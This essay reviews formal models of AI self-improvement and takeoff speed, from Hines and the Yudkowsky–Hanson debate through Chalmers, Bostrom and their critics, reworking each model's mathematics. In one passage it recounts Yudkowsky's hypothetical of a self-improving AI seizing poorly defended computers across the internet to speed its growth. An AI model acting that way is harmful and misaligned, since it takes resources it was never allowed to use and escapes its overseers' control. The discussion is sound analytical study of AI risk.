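Hines's last model has a system with two parts, one that it can modify and one that it can't. Each cycle of its work must pass through both. If the fixed part runs at speed n and the modifiable part at speed m, a cycle takes 1/n + 1/m, and total capability is

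c = 1 / (1/n + 1/m)

The system uses this capability to speed up the modifiable part. Each cycle takes at least 1/n no matter how large m becomes, so c cannot exceed n.

With n = 10, a starting m of 1 and k = 0.5 per year, the modifiable part causes most of the delay at first, and growth is close to exponential. Capability reaches half its limit after 6.4 years, 90 percent after 27 years and 99 percent after 212 years. By then, the modifiable part is almost a thousand times as fast as at the start.

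Economists would recognise the formula as a production function, an equation for how much a given mix of inputs produces. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5. A small increase in n adds (c/n)² to c per unit, and a small increase in m adds (c/m)². The first divided by the second is (m/n)², so when m/n rises by 1 percent, the effect of extra n on c rises by about 2 percent relative to that of extra m. The elasticity is the first percentage divided by the second.

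If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed part limits the capability of the whole system. If it is 1 and the two parts are equally important, c is √(n·m), and capability grows linearly without limit. Above 1, the system can eventually do without the fixed part, and growth becomes exponential. If the parts are perfect substitutes, c is n + m, and m follows Hines's engineer-and-system equation, with the fixed part in place of the engineer.

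Hines didn't say what the fixed part might be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that sceptics often suggest hardware, and later estimates of how far computing power limits AI research are attempts to measure the same elasticity. People may also go on improving the fixed part. If they add one unit a year to n, the self-improving part soon far exceeds it, but the capability of the whole system ends up growing by only about one unit a year.

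## Yudkowsky's self-feeding curve, 2008 to 2013, and its critics

Hines's models all allow an AI to improve gradually, over years. Two months before Hines posted them, Yudkowsky had argued on Overcoming Bias that a gradual takeoff was very unlikely, in a debate with Hanson, who had started the blog. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed the argument.

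In November 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about method. Yudkowsky thought nothing in history was similar enough to a self-improving AI to serve as a guide, so people could only reason from causes. Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, replied that people have many other ways of thinking about new things, and that the real issue was which general categories to use. He preferred the categories economists use to study growth, and compared AI with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, each of which had suddenly raised the growth rate.

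Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". He meant that within weeks or hours, one system would become far more capable than anything else on Earth.

### Feeding a curve into itself

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the argument in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" the next day. His simplest example is a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year earns the same amount every year, so total earnings follow a straight line, y = k·t. If the investor instead buys more bonds with the interest, earnings each year are proportional to what has already built up, so dy/dt = k·y and earnings grow exponentially.

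In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December, Yudkowsky turned this into a general rule. Take any curve of progress under constant outside effort, y = F(t), and replace it with

dy/dt = F(y)

The output now sets the effort. He called this folding the curve in on itself.

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans, and their brains had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains had then stayed roughly constant while knowledge grew exponentially or a little faster. If an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking, its discoveries would also improve the mind that made them. He thought it would be "really odd" if progress still followed the same curve as before.

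His fullest example imagines human researchers running as software on the chips they design. Let s be the speed of the chips and y the subjective time the researchers have lived through. If chip speed grows exponentially with research time, then s = e^y, and because faster chips make subjective time pass faster,

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), so s = 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. This is the continuous form of the 1996 halving series, and also Moravec's computers-only model. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not very interesting, since it makes minds faster without making them smarter.

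The same post contains a useful way to test the strength of a feedback loop, which is to change the output by hand and see how much the pace of progress responds. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, without any of the knowledge used to build them. He guessed that the doubling time of chips would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. If the researchers ran on the chips, a 64-fold increase in speed would make progress 64 times as fast.

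In dx/dt = k·x^p, the percentage growth rate is proportional to x^(p−1), so these guesses can be converted into values of the growth exponent p. Computers ten years ahead would be about a hundred times as powerful, so Yudkowsky's guess for Intel implies 100^(p−1) = 18/17, and p is about 1.01. For the researchers running on chips, 64^(p−1) = 64, and p is 2. Yudkowsky wrote that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers," which is a better answer than he had given in 1998 to the objection that engineers already used computers to design computers.

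The figure for Intel was a guess. One commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without simulating them on recent machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many older computers, but admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. If better computers would have halved the doubling time, p for the ordinary chip industry would have been about 1.15.

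### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky thought some self-feeding curves would level off. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can process its own code and make itself faster, but only once. EURISKO modified some of its own rules and then ran out of improvements. He claimed that a self-improving system would either stall in this way or take off too fast for people to react. For a gradual takeoff, he thought, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow condition he called "the soft takeoff keyhole".

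The general growth equation can be used to check how narrow the keyhole is. Suppose ability grows as t^a under constant effort. After folding, ability is x = y^a, where y is accumulated research, and research accumulates at a rate proportional to x. Leaving out constants,

dx/dt = a·y^(a−1)·x = a·x^(2 − 1/a)

so p = 2 − 1/a. The table applies this to several curves. The last column gives the time for a thousandfold gain with k = 0.347 a year, as in the earlier examples.

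| Progress under constant effort | Progress after folding | p | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(1/3) | square root | −1 | 1.4 million |
| t^(1/2) | straight line | 0 | 2,900 |
| t^(2/3) | quadratic | 0.5 | 177 |
| t | exponential | 1 | 20 |
| t² | infinite in finite time | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| e^t | infinite in finite time | 2 | 2.9 |

An exact exponential is a narrow target, since only one value of p produces it, but a takeoff can be gradual without being exponential. In the last three rows, the thousandfold gain takes between 3 and 20 years, which is fast but still leaves people time to notice. In the third row, ability grows faster every year but never explodes.

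Yudkowsky missed some of this middle ground. He told Hanson that if returns are "sublinear", the folded version will be slower than the original. That is true only while the machines are slower than the people they replace. Once they are faster, they do more than a year of research in each calendar year and must be ahead. With a = 1/2, for example, folding turns square-root growth into linear growth.

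The history he relied on also needs adjusting for the growing number of researchers, as Kitchen and Hanson had pointed out in the 1990s. If that number grew by 10 percent a year while chip speed doubled every two years, speed grew roughly as the 3.6th power of accumulated research, not exponentially. Folding that curve gives p of about 1.7 instead of 2, which still means an explosion. If the number of researchers had grown faster than chip speed, the exponent a would be below 1 and there would be no explosion.

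The table also shows that p alone can't produce a takeoff within weeks. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that the constant in the equation can have any value, so there is no clear boundary between a fast takeoff and a slow one. To improve a thousandfold in four weeks, an AI with p = 1 would have to double its ability every 2.8 days. With p = 2, its first doubling could take two weeks, but that is still an extraordinary starting pace.

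Yudkowsky offered several reasons to expect such a pace. Processors performed billions of steps a second, while neurons fired perhaps a hundred times. An AI might also suddenly get much more hardware. He imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. It then took over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, he wrote, that would be "quite a speedup". The fifty years would become five. This is a change in k, not p, and reducing the time to weeks would require further changes.

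Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when the AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Without such a jump, an explosive curve spends a long time at speeds people can follow. Suppose p = 2 and ability takes ten years to double at first. Almost 20 years pass before doubling takes less than a month, and by then ability has risen 128-fold. Such a curve must cross the whole range of human timescales as it rises, so it does not need luck to hit the keyhole.

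### How likely is a narrow target?

Yudkowsky had said that the course of a takeoff was too irregular for mathematics to predict. A commenter asked how he could then rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Apophis, an asteroid that passes close to Earth. Predicting its exact path, he said, is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth.

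The distinction is sound, but to get a probability from the size of a keyhole, one must also know how the possible paths are spread around it. Astronomers can work that out from the errors in their observations. For a self-improving AI, one needs a prior, a judgement made in advance about how likely each value of p is. If every value between 0 and 2 is equally likely, the chance that p falls between 0.9 and 1.1 is 10 percent. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is 68 percent. Someone impressed by how long economies have grown at steady percentage rates might choose the second prior.

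The width of the target range around 1 also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ability has no natural unit, and squaring every test score changes an exponent of 1.2 to 1.1. An exponent of exactly 1 stays at 1, so the boundary between slowing and accelerating growth doesn't depend on the scale, but "close to 1" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

Hanson objected to the prior in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". He imagined a company that examines many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class it loses most of a million-dollar investment, and in the fast class it soon makes billions. The company concludes that the investment is good even if the fast class has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right. Hanson replied that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, and few nations or species ever grow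 a thousandfold. Explosive curves may therefore make up half of the possible models and still have less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected the vast majority of AIs not to take off. But he argued that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had matched their most extravagant forecasts, so no universal law of diminishing returns could rule out a takeoff. This reply addresses whether explosions are possible, but Hanson had claimed only that they are rare. Still, a base rate drawn from companies is useful only to the extent that AIs resemble companies, and no company has ever been able to redesign the minds of its staff.

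### The nuclear pile

In 2008, Yudkowsky returned to the chain-reaction comparison he had used in 1998, this time with a full example. "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, the average number of further splits that each split causes, corresponds to m in the 1998 version.

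On 2 December 1942 Fermi's pile was 57 layers high, and he had calculated that its multiplication factor, m, would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team pulled out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, in small steps. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, which brought m to 1.0006, and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. They let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings.

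Yudkowsky argued that a tiny change in m, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, completely changes how the pile behaves. Someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. He suggested estimating an average m for a self-improving AI too, but acknowledged one large difference. A pile repeats the same step, while a program can't make the same improvement to the same code twice and has to discover a new one each time.

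The example is good evidence for thresholds, but it does not support an explosion in the sense of p above 1, because the number of neutrons grows exponentially when m is fixed. The speed of that growth does not depend on m alone. At an m of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting. Fermi's pile doubled its output in about two minutes, so each round took about a tenth of a second on average. Yudkowsky later noted that with the same m, output can double in a tenth of a second in a pile where the reaction doesn't have to wait for the slower neutrons. This 1,200-fold difference in speed comes entirely from the time each round takes, called the generation time, which Ord later described as a neglected parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

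Fermi's pile also hit a narrow target, a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006. The team managed this because they had calculated where the target was and could adjust the control rod. A target's narrowness matters less when someone is aiming at it. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson about the need for precision, though he doubted that AI developers would know enough to achieve it.

### Tested and untested abstractions

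Hanson objected mainly that Yudkowsky had invented his own concepts and never tried them on anything familiar. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post "Whence Your Abstractions", he wrote that economists' ideas about growth had been "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers". On 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that new theories are far too easy to make up, that they should be tested where people already know a lot, and that in distant cases there is little choice but to rely on what has worked in familiar ones.

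For folding, this demand means showing that the rule y = F(t) → dy/dt = F(y) explains some past change in growth. Yudkowsky had examples of loops that stalled, but no case of a folded curve that took off. When he presented the model of researchers running on chips, Hanson called it "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. Hanson also objected to the word "recursive", because a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow may or may not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky answered that he used the word to describe the difference between two versions of a system, one with the loop closed and one without.

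Yudkowsky answered the main complaint by arguing that past data often fit several theories equally well. He again used Moore's law as his example, since it looks the same in calendar time and in research time until researchers speed up. He asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have followed the same dates if a computer could have run a human-level researcher by 1970. Hanson pointed to his own growth model with machine workers, and Yudkowsky objected that it took the pace of Moore's law as given and included no minds faster than human ones. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take on before it too became untested.

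Each had found a real weakness in the other's position. Testing a theory on past growth can't reveal the effect of a feedback loop that was not yet running. But that is a reason to be uncertain about p, whereas Yudkowsky claimed to know that one range of outcomes was very unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether the growing quantity was one program or the whole economy, a question Yudkowsky had hardly addressed in 1998. Yudkowsky now argued that AI programs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned. His evidence was that AI programmers at the time could buy raw data but no ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. He therefore expected improvements to stay inside the program that made them, while Hanson, citing the three earlier jumps in growth, expected them to spread.

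Hanson later restated his case more modestly in *Foom Debate, Again*, calling the three jumps a "useful if weak" source of expectations. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate had jumped only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause a jump unless there was reason to think it special. Yudkowsky's folding argument is an attempt to give such a reason, so the disagreement again depends on how strong the feedback is.

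### The 2013 report

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit Yudkowsky had co-founded, published his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He agreed with Sandberg that earlier formulas mostly described economic or technological growth and had hardly dealt with Good's argument. He identified the central question as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a system gains by spending its thinking on a larger, faster or better-designed brain.

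In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that the curve would almost certainly miss the narrow "keyhole" for a soft takeoff. By 2013 he still expected an explosion, but he treated the shape of the curve as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in and state which ones history had ruled out. For example, someone who expects returns to fall steeply would need a curve on which natural selection could still get from an ape's brain to a human one in a few million years.

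The report's evidence includes human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs. The evolutionary argument had already appeared in the 2008 posts. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of the same size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Evolution also did not take ten times as long over the later stages as over the earlier ones. Yudkowsky inferred that returns had not been diminishing on the way to human intelligence, even though evolution works without insight.

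Hanson had answered in 2008 that a fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show this. Another reader suggested that conditions may have favoured intelligence only for a while, and that people notice the rapid rise because it produced them. Even if the fossil record shows good returns up to the human level, an intelligence explosion depends on returns above it.

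Kurzweil had pointed to logarithmic returns in chess, which seemed to count against Yudkowsky. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had argued that these returns were a feature of crude search. The computer Deep Blue worked through possible moves, whereas human players learn patterns, and their ratings seem to rise roughly in line with the time they spend studying. Whether Kurzweil's point applies to AI research then depends on which kind of search that research resembles, which can't be determined from chess.

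The report does not carry out its own proposal. It contains no fitted return curve, no estimate of p and no probabilities for the competing curves, and it sets aside the question of what an AI would want. But Yudkowsky did use it to ask for something people could measure. Fifteen years earlier he had refused to give Hanson a technical analysis, and he was now asking everyone in the debate for one.

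### Two small models on blogs

A LessWrong post from the same year, *Why AI may not foom*, tried putting numbers into the simplest equation. It uses u for the quality of an AI's software, h for its hardware and r for how easy improvements are to find:

du/dt = r·h·u

With fixed hardware, software quality grows exponentially. To estimate the rate, the post assumes that AI research began in 2000 and by 2080 produces a system as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined. Measured in years of research, the system's software quality is then 80, and at that point it is improving by one unit a year. The growth rate is therefore 1/80, or 1.25 percent a year, and quality doubles in about 55 years (the post gives 58).

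The result is surprisingly slow because of the choice of units. Counting quality in years of research assumes that each year adds the same amount. This is the straight line y = k·t in Yudkowsky's bond example, and folding a straight line always gives an exponential. If each year of research multiplies the system's speed by 1.4, as chip research did, the speed becomes infinite in about three years from the same starting point.

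The post gives better reasons for caution elsewhere. In an AI made of many parts, a large improvement to any one part would do little for the whole, because the others would limit it, as Hines's fixed part does. The post also cites an estimate that compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times as fast. A commenter replied that an AI could replace its algorithms as well as recompile them, and that better methods had brought gains of about a thousand times in some physics simulations.

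The computer scientist Aaron Roth wrote the second model in *Takeoff speed: simple asymptotics in a toy model* (2018). Let R be the amount of AI research done so far and I the intelligence of the system. Research proceeds at a rate equal to intelligence, and intelligence depends on accumulated research:

dR/dt = I, I = f(R)

This is Yudkowsky's folding rule in different letters, since together the two equations give dR/dt = f(R). But Roth chose slower curves to fold. With f(R) = R^(1−ε), where ε measures how quickly returns diminish, the solution is

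I = (1 + ε·t)^((1−ε)/ε)

For any ε above zero, intelligence grows polynomially, as a fixed power of time. With square-root returns, it grows linearly. With logarithmic returns, it is still below 17 after a million time steps and takes about 370 billion to reach 30. Growth is exponential only when ε = 0, meaning that returns do not diminish. Roth thought very few tasks were like that, and so doubted the case for an explosion.

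Roth and Yudkowsky both noticed that growth is exponential only at one exact level of returns, with slower growth on one side and faster growth on the other. Roth thought returns would almost certainly fall on the slower side, while Yudkowsky thought that progress so far put them on the faster side. Roth did note that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time if ε is below zero.

A commenter objected that Roth's starting point was unnatural because a clever trick usually improves a program by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Intelligence would then grow exponentially with research even before any folding. Roth agreed that this made stronger feedback more plausible.

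The same commenter pointed out that the model has a fixed stock of machines. In a typical growth model, an economy can spend its output on research or on building more machines. Let K be the number of machines, and suppose that total output is K·R^ε, where ε now measures how strongly research raises the output of each machine. If fixed shares of output go to machines and to research, K and R end up growing in proportion to each other, so

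dR/dt = constant × R^(1+ε)

The growth exponent is above 1 for any positive ε. With ε = 1/3, Roth's fixed machines would follow a square-root curve, while the growing stock of machines would reach infinity in finite time. The commenter thought this would take years rather than weeks, because building things is slower than rewriting software.

The reply assumes that twice as many machines always produce twice as much. If land, energy or raw materials are limited, output might grow only as K^α, with α below 1, and the growth exponent becomes α + ε. With ε = 1/3, an explosion requires α above 2/3.

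## Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Bostrom's quotient

Chalmers introduced the argument about returns to academic philosophy in a 2010 article, as a premise stated in words. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter describes the article as the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. It led to a symposium with 26 contributions, which Chalmers answered in 2012. In 2014, Bostrom published an explicit equation in a book.

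### Chalmers's chain of machines

Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He adopts Good's argument that each machine can design a better one, and expects this process to reach AI++ within decades of the first AI+, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

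Good's wording allowed for improvements that keep shrinking, so that their total stays small. Chalmers rules this out with his proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

To write this as an equation, let D(x) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence x can produce. The thesis requires that D(x)/x never falls as x rises. If people can build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, every later machine is then at least δ times as intelligent as its designer, and after n generations

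x_n ≥ δ^n · x_0

The chain doesn't have to continue forever. Chalmers points out that a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, which is 49 if δ is 1.1.

"Proportionate" is vague, and small changes in its meaning produce very different results. In the table, the designers start at 1 and their first machine is always 10 percent better.

| Gain at each generation | Level after 10 generations | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
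|---|---|---|
| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.21 | never |
| Shrinks as 1/n (10%, 5%, 3.3%) | 1.33 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Fixed amount (10%, 9.1%, 8.3%) | 2.0 | 990 |
| Fixed percentage (10% every time) | 2.6 | 49 |
| Doubles each time (10%, 20%, 40%) | 5 million | 7 |

Only the last two patterns satisfy the thesis. Chalmers gives the halving pattern, in which intelligence levels off 21 percent above where it started, as an example of how the thesis might fail. The fixed-amount pattern fits an earlier step of his article, where he defines a significant improvement as a difference in intelligence, then suggests using a ratio instead.

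The table counts generations, so turning it into a growth curve requires an assumption about how long each design takes. If every design takes a time T, a fixed percentage gain gives

dx/dt = (ln δ / T)·x

which is exponential growth. With 10 percent gains and two years per design, a hundredfold increase takes 98 years. If more intelligent machines also design faster, in proportion to their intelligence, growth is hyperbolic and infinitely many generations fit into 22 years.

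Chalmers expects short design times because the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. In his example, each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and twice as fast, and the first design takes two years. Both speed and intelligence then become infinite after four years, but almost all the growth is in speed. Intelligence first doubles less than six days before the four years are up. It reaches 100 times its starting level only in the last millionth of a second, when the machines are already more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first one.

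Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is brief. He writes that Turing was a somewhat better designer than the average person, and that this made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without designing anything comparable.

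Chalmers can answer the point about Turing's contemporaries, because he allows any self-amplifying ability, such as programming, to take the place of intelligence. He has only a weaker reply to the complaint about a single observation, which is that the thesis has to hold for a few dozen generations and not for all possible machines.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to how fast a takeoff would be. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. To compare them he wrote

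dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is "recalcitrance", which measures how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and doubling the recalcitrance halves it.

The effort comes from three places:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

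O_system is the work the machine does on itself, and O_project is the work of the team that owns it. O_world covers only the outside work that helps this system, such as published research and better chips. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where O_system exceeds the other two combined. He expects outside effort to grow before the crossover because a promising machine attracts money and researchers. After that point, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort that produces the next one.

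Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. He lists several reasons why it might be low around the human level. Programmers might have everything in place except one key insight. A machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

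### The two cases in Bostrom's box

A box in the chapter works through two examples. In one, recalcitrance is constant and the machine does all the work on itself, so that O = I. Then

dI/dt = I / R, and I = A·exp(t/R)

where A is the starting level. Growth is exponential and doubles every 0.693·R. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be mere seconds in some scenarios, but the equation is equally compatible with a century.

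The other example starts before the machine contributes anything. Outside effort is constant at c, and the system doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law combined with better software. Steady effort that produces exponential growth means that recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Bostrom assumes that it goes on falling in this way once the machine joins in, which gives

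dI/dt = (c + I)·I

The machine matches the outside effort when I = c. Counting time from that crossover, the solution is

I = c / (2·exp(−c·t) − 1)

With c = 0.693/18, or 0.0385 a month, Bostrom's figures are nearly right.

| Event | Months after crossover, book | Months after crossover, exact |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 7.5 | 7.47 |
| Thousandfold gain | 17.9 | 17.97 |
| Infinity | 18 | 18 |

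The thousandfold gain should round to 18.0, and it comes only 19 hours before the infinity. The book also makes a small slip in saying that "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant" fails at the physical limit on growth, since recalcitrance has been falling throughout this example.

Moravec solved this equation in 1999 for people and computers doing research together, with an ordinary doubling time of 18 months instead of two years.

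Both of Bostrom's examples are cases of one rule. If the machine does all the work of improving itself and recalcitrance changes as I^r, the growth exponent p is 1 − r. Constant recalcitrance (r = 0) gives p = 1, and recalcitrance falling as 1/I (r = −1) gives p = 2.

### A definition or a prediction?

Rearranging the formula gives R = O / (dI/dt), so recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation true, and no course of events could contradict the equation. Bostrom admits that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and adds that anyone who knew the effort and the rate of progress could calculate the recalcitrance.

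Newton's second law has a similar form, with acceleration equal to force divided by mass. It can be used to predict motion because a body's mass, measured in one experiment, is the same in the next. Bostrom's formula needs an equivalent rule for how recalcitrance behaves, and the whole forecast depends on that rule.

In Bostrom's second example, a system's capability has doubled every 18 months. If effort was constant, recalcitrance fell as 1/I, and the trend reaches infinity in finite time. If effort also doubled every 18 months, recalcitrance was constant, and the same record of progress leads to an ordinary exponential. In an endnote, Bostrom concedes that the chip industry's inputs had risen, so the hardware progress described by Moore's law was slower per unit of effort. He suggests that adding software progress makes the 18-month figure more plausible, but gives no numbers.

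The formula is still useful because it separates the amount of effort from the difficulty of improvement. A forecaster who expects fast growth has to say whether it comes from more effort, easier improvements, or both.

### How far away is the crossover?

The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book in 2014. Her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps and labels the quotient "true by definition". Grace did not think the argument held. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that either growth would already be explosive before the crossover or the crossover would be close.

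Bostrom counts his 18 months from the crossover, but his takeoff begins earlier, when a machine matches one human. The same equation gives the time between the two. If a human-level machine contributes a tenth as much as everyone else working on it, the crossover comes 3.7 years after takeoff begins. If it contributes a thousandth as much, the crossover comes after 13.5 years, and the whole takeoff lasts about 15 years.

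Grace used Google to illustrate the distance from the crossover. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster. Its staff might spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, so they would save 0.05 percent of that time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The test Yudkowsky applied to Intel's engineers gives a growth exponent of about 1.005. To get close to the crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff use, including help with organising their thoughts.

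She also looked for evidence that attention speeds up research, and chose renewable energy as a test case before seeing the results. Government funding had risen steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. By several measures, progress in the technology hardly sped up, and by some it followed a nearly straight line. This is only one case, and research money may take years to have an effect, but the result counts against assuming that a machine will improve quickly because people are excited about it.

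Bostrom's best reply is that outside effort doesn't have to stay constant. If it rises tenfold in his second example, the crossover requires ten times as much intelligence, but progress towards it is also ten times as fast. The machine then gets there in less than two years instead of 13.5. Growth could also be fast without any crossover if many AI projects improve one another's work. Each project would then depend mainly on the others, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one machine improving itself.

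A commenter in the reading group asked why the easy gains would still be available, since a project that could read the whole internet, or cheaply buy a thousand times more hardware, would surely have done so before its machine reached the human level. The objection has proved a good one for reading, because developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text from the start. Another commenter replied that a machine with human-level reasoning, enormous knowledge and great speed would be superhuman as soon as it appeared. That may be true, but it concerns the takeoff's starting point rather than its speed.

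### Does recalcitrance rise?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that improvement would get harder as intelligence rose. In his model, effort and recalcitrance both increase in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (a₁·I + b₁) / (a₂·I + b₂)

When I is large, the constants b₁ and b₂ hardly matter and the rate of growth approaches a₁/a₂. Intelligence then grows linearly, and Benthall concludes that there is no explosion.

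The conclusion holds eventually, but it may take a very long time to do so. Suppose a₁, b₁ and b₂ are all 1, time is in years, and intelligence starts at 1. We can then vary a₂, which sets how steeply recalcitrance rises.

| Rise in recalcitrance (a₂) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 |
| 0.001 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 105 |
| 1 | 999 |

In every row except the top one, intelligence eventually grows linearly. But with a₂ = 0.001, the machine becomes a thousand times as intelligent only a year later than it would with constant recalcitrance. Benthall's argument therefore needs an estimate of a₂, which he does not supply.

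He does give a reason to expect steep slopes, based on prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. It can improve its accuracy only until its calculations are exact, and its speed only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to change its prior, because any reason for changing it would have to come from data. Better data can help without limit, but the predictor must collect it from the world.

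These limits are real, but they show where improvement stops, not how hard it is before then. A program whose calculations are still crude may have a great deal of easy improvement left. Benthall also sets aside hardware and data because they depend on the machine's surroundings, but Bostrom expected much of the quick progress to come from them. Benthall says that the argument is not decisive. He is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses the depletion of easy gains several times in the book, and argues that a takeoff could still be fast if effort grew quickly enough.

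Thorstad gives a broader argument for rising recalcitrance. He says good ideas usually get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He adds that a single slow component can hold back a system, as in Hines's fixed-part model, and that chips are running into limits set by heat and the size of atoms. He thinks sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so people who predict it need correspondingly strong evidence.

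Thorstad also writes that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of improvement. The size of this effect depends on how much the machine's intelligence has to grow. If recalcitrance rises by 7 percent with each doubling of intelligence, the growth exponent is 0.9. With the pace constant used earlier, 0.347 a year, a thousandfold gain then takes 29 years instead of 20, and a millionfold gain takes 86 years instead of 40. A small decline therefore does little to rule out Chalmers's hundredfold gain within decades, though a large decline would rule it out.

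### What counts as a unit of intelligence

Thorstad's most direct attack is on Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold. Thorstad takes this to show that recalcitrance was rising, whereas Bostrom's second example requires it to fall.

But Thorstad, like Bostrom, defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit* of intelligence, and each doubling adds more units than the last. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over the period. A doubling that started in 2014 would therefore add about three million times as many units as one that started in 1971, for eighteen times the effort. If capacity is the measure of intelligence, recalcitrance fell more than 150,000-fold, roughly as I^(−0.8). This gives a growth exponent of 1.8, not far from Bostrom's 2.

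This correction does not affect Thorstad's second argument. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Their chess ratings, by contrast, rose by about the same amount each year while the effort rose eighteenfold, so by that measure recalcitrance rose too.

Chalmers recognized this difficulty in 2010, noting that any measure of intelligence for which his argument works can be rescaled, perhaps with a logarithm, into one for which it fails. He proposed using only measures that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence, but intuition is not enough to choose between transistor counts and chess ratings.

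Bostrom's equation is more specific, because setting O_system equal to I equates intelligence with the amount of design work a machine can do. Chess ratings are a poor measure of that, since two copies of a program may do nearly twice as much design work as one without playing better chess. Transistor counts are no better, because most of the chips made in those fifty years never did any design work. Neither record can therefore show how recalcitrance behaves in the units the equation requires.

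## What the formulas counted and what they left out

Bostrom's equation describes the growth of I, while Solomonoff tracked the size of a research community, Yudkowsky the speed of chips, and Kurzweil the world's knowledge. In the general equation, dx/dt = k·x^p, x can stand for any of these quantities.

| Formula | What x stands for | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|
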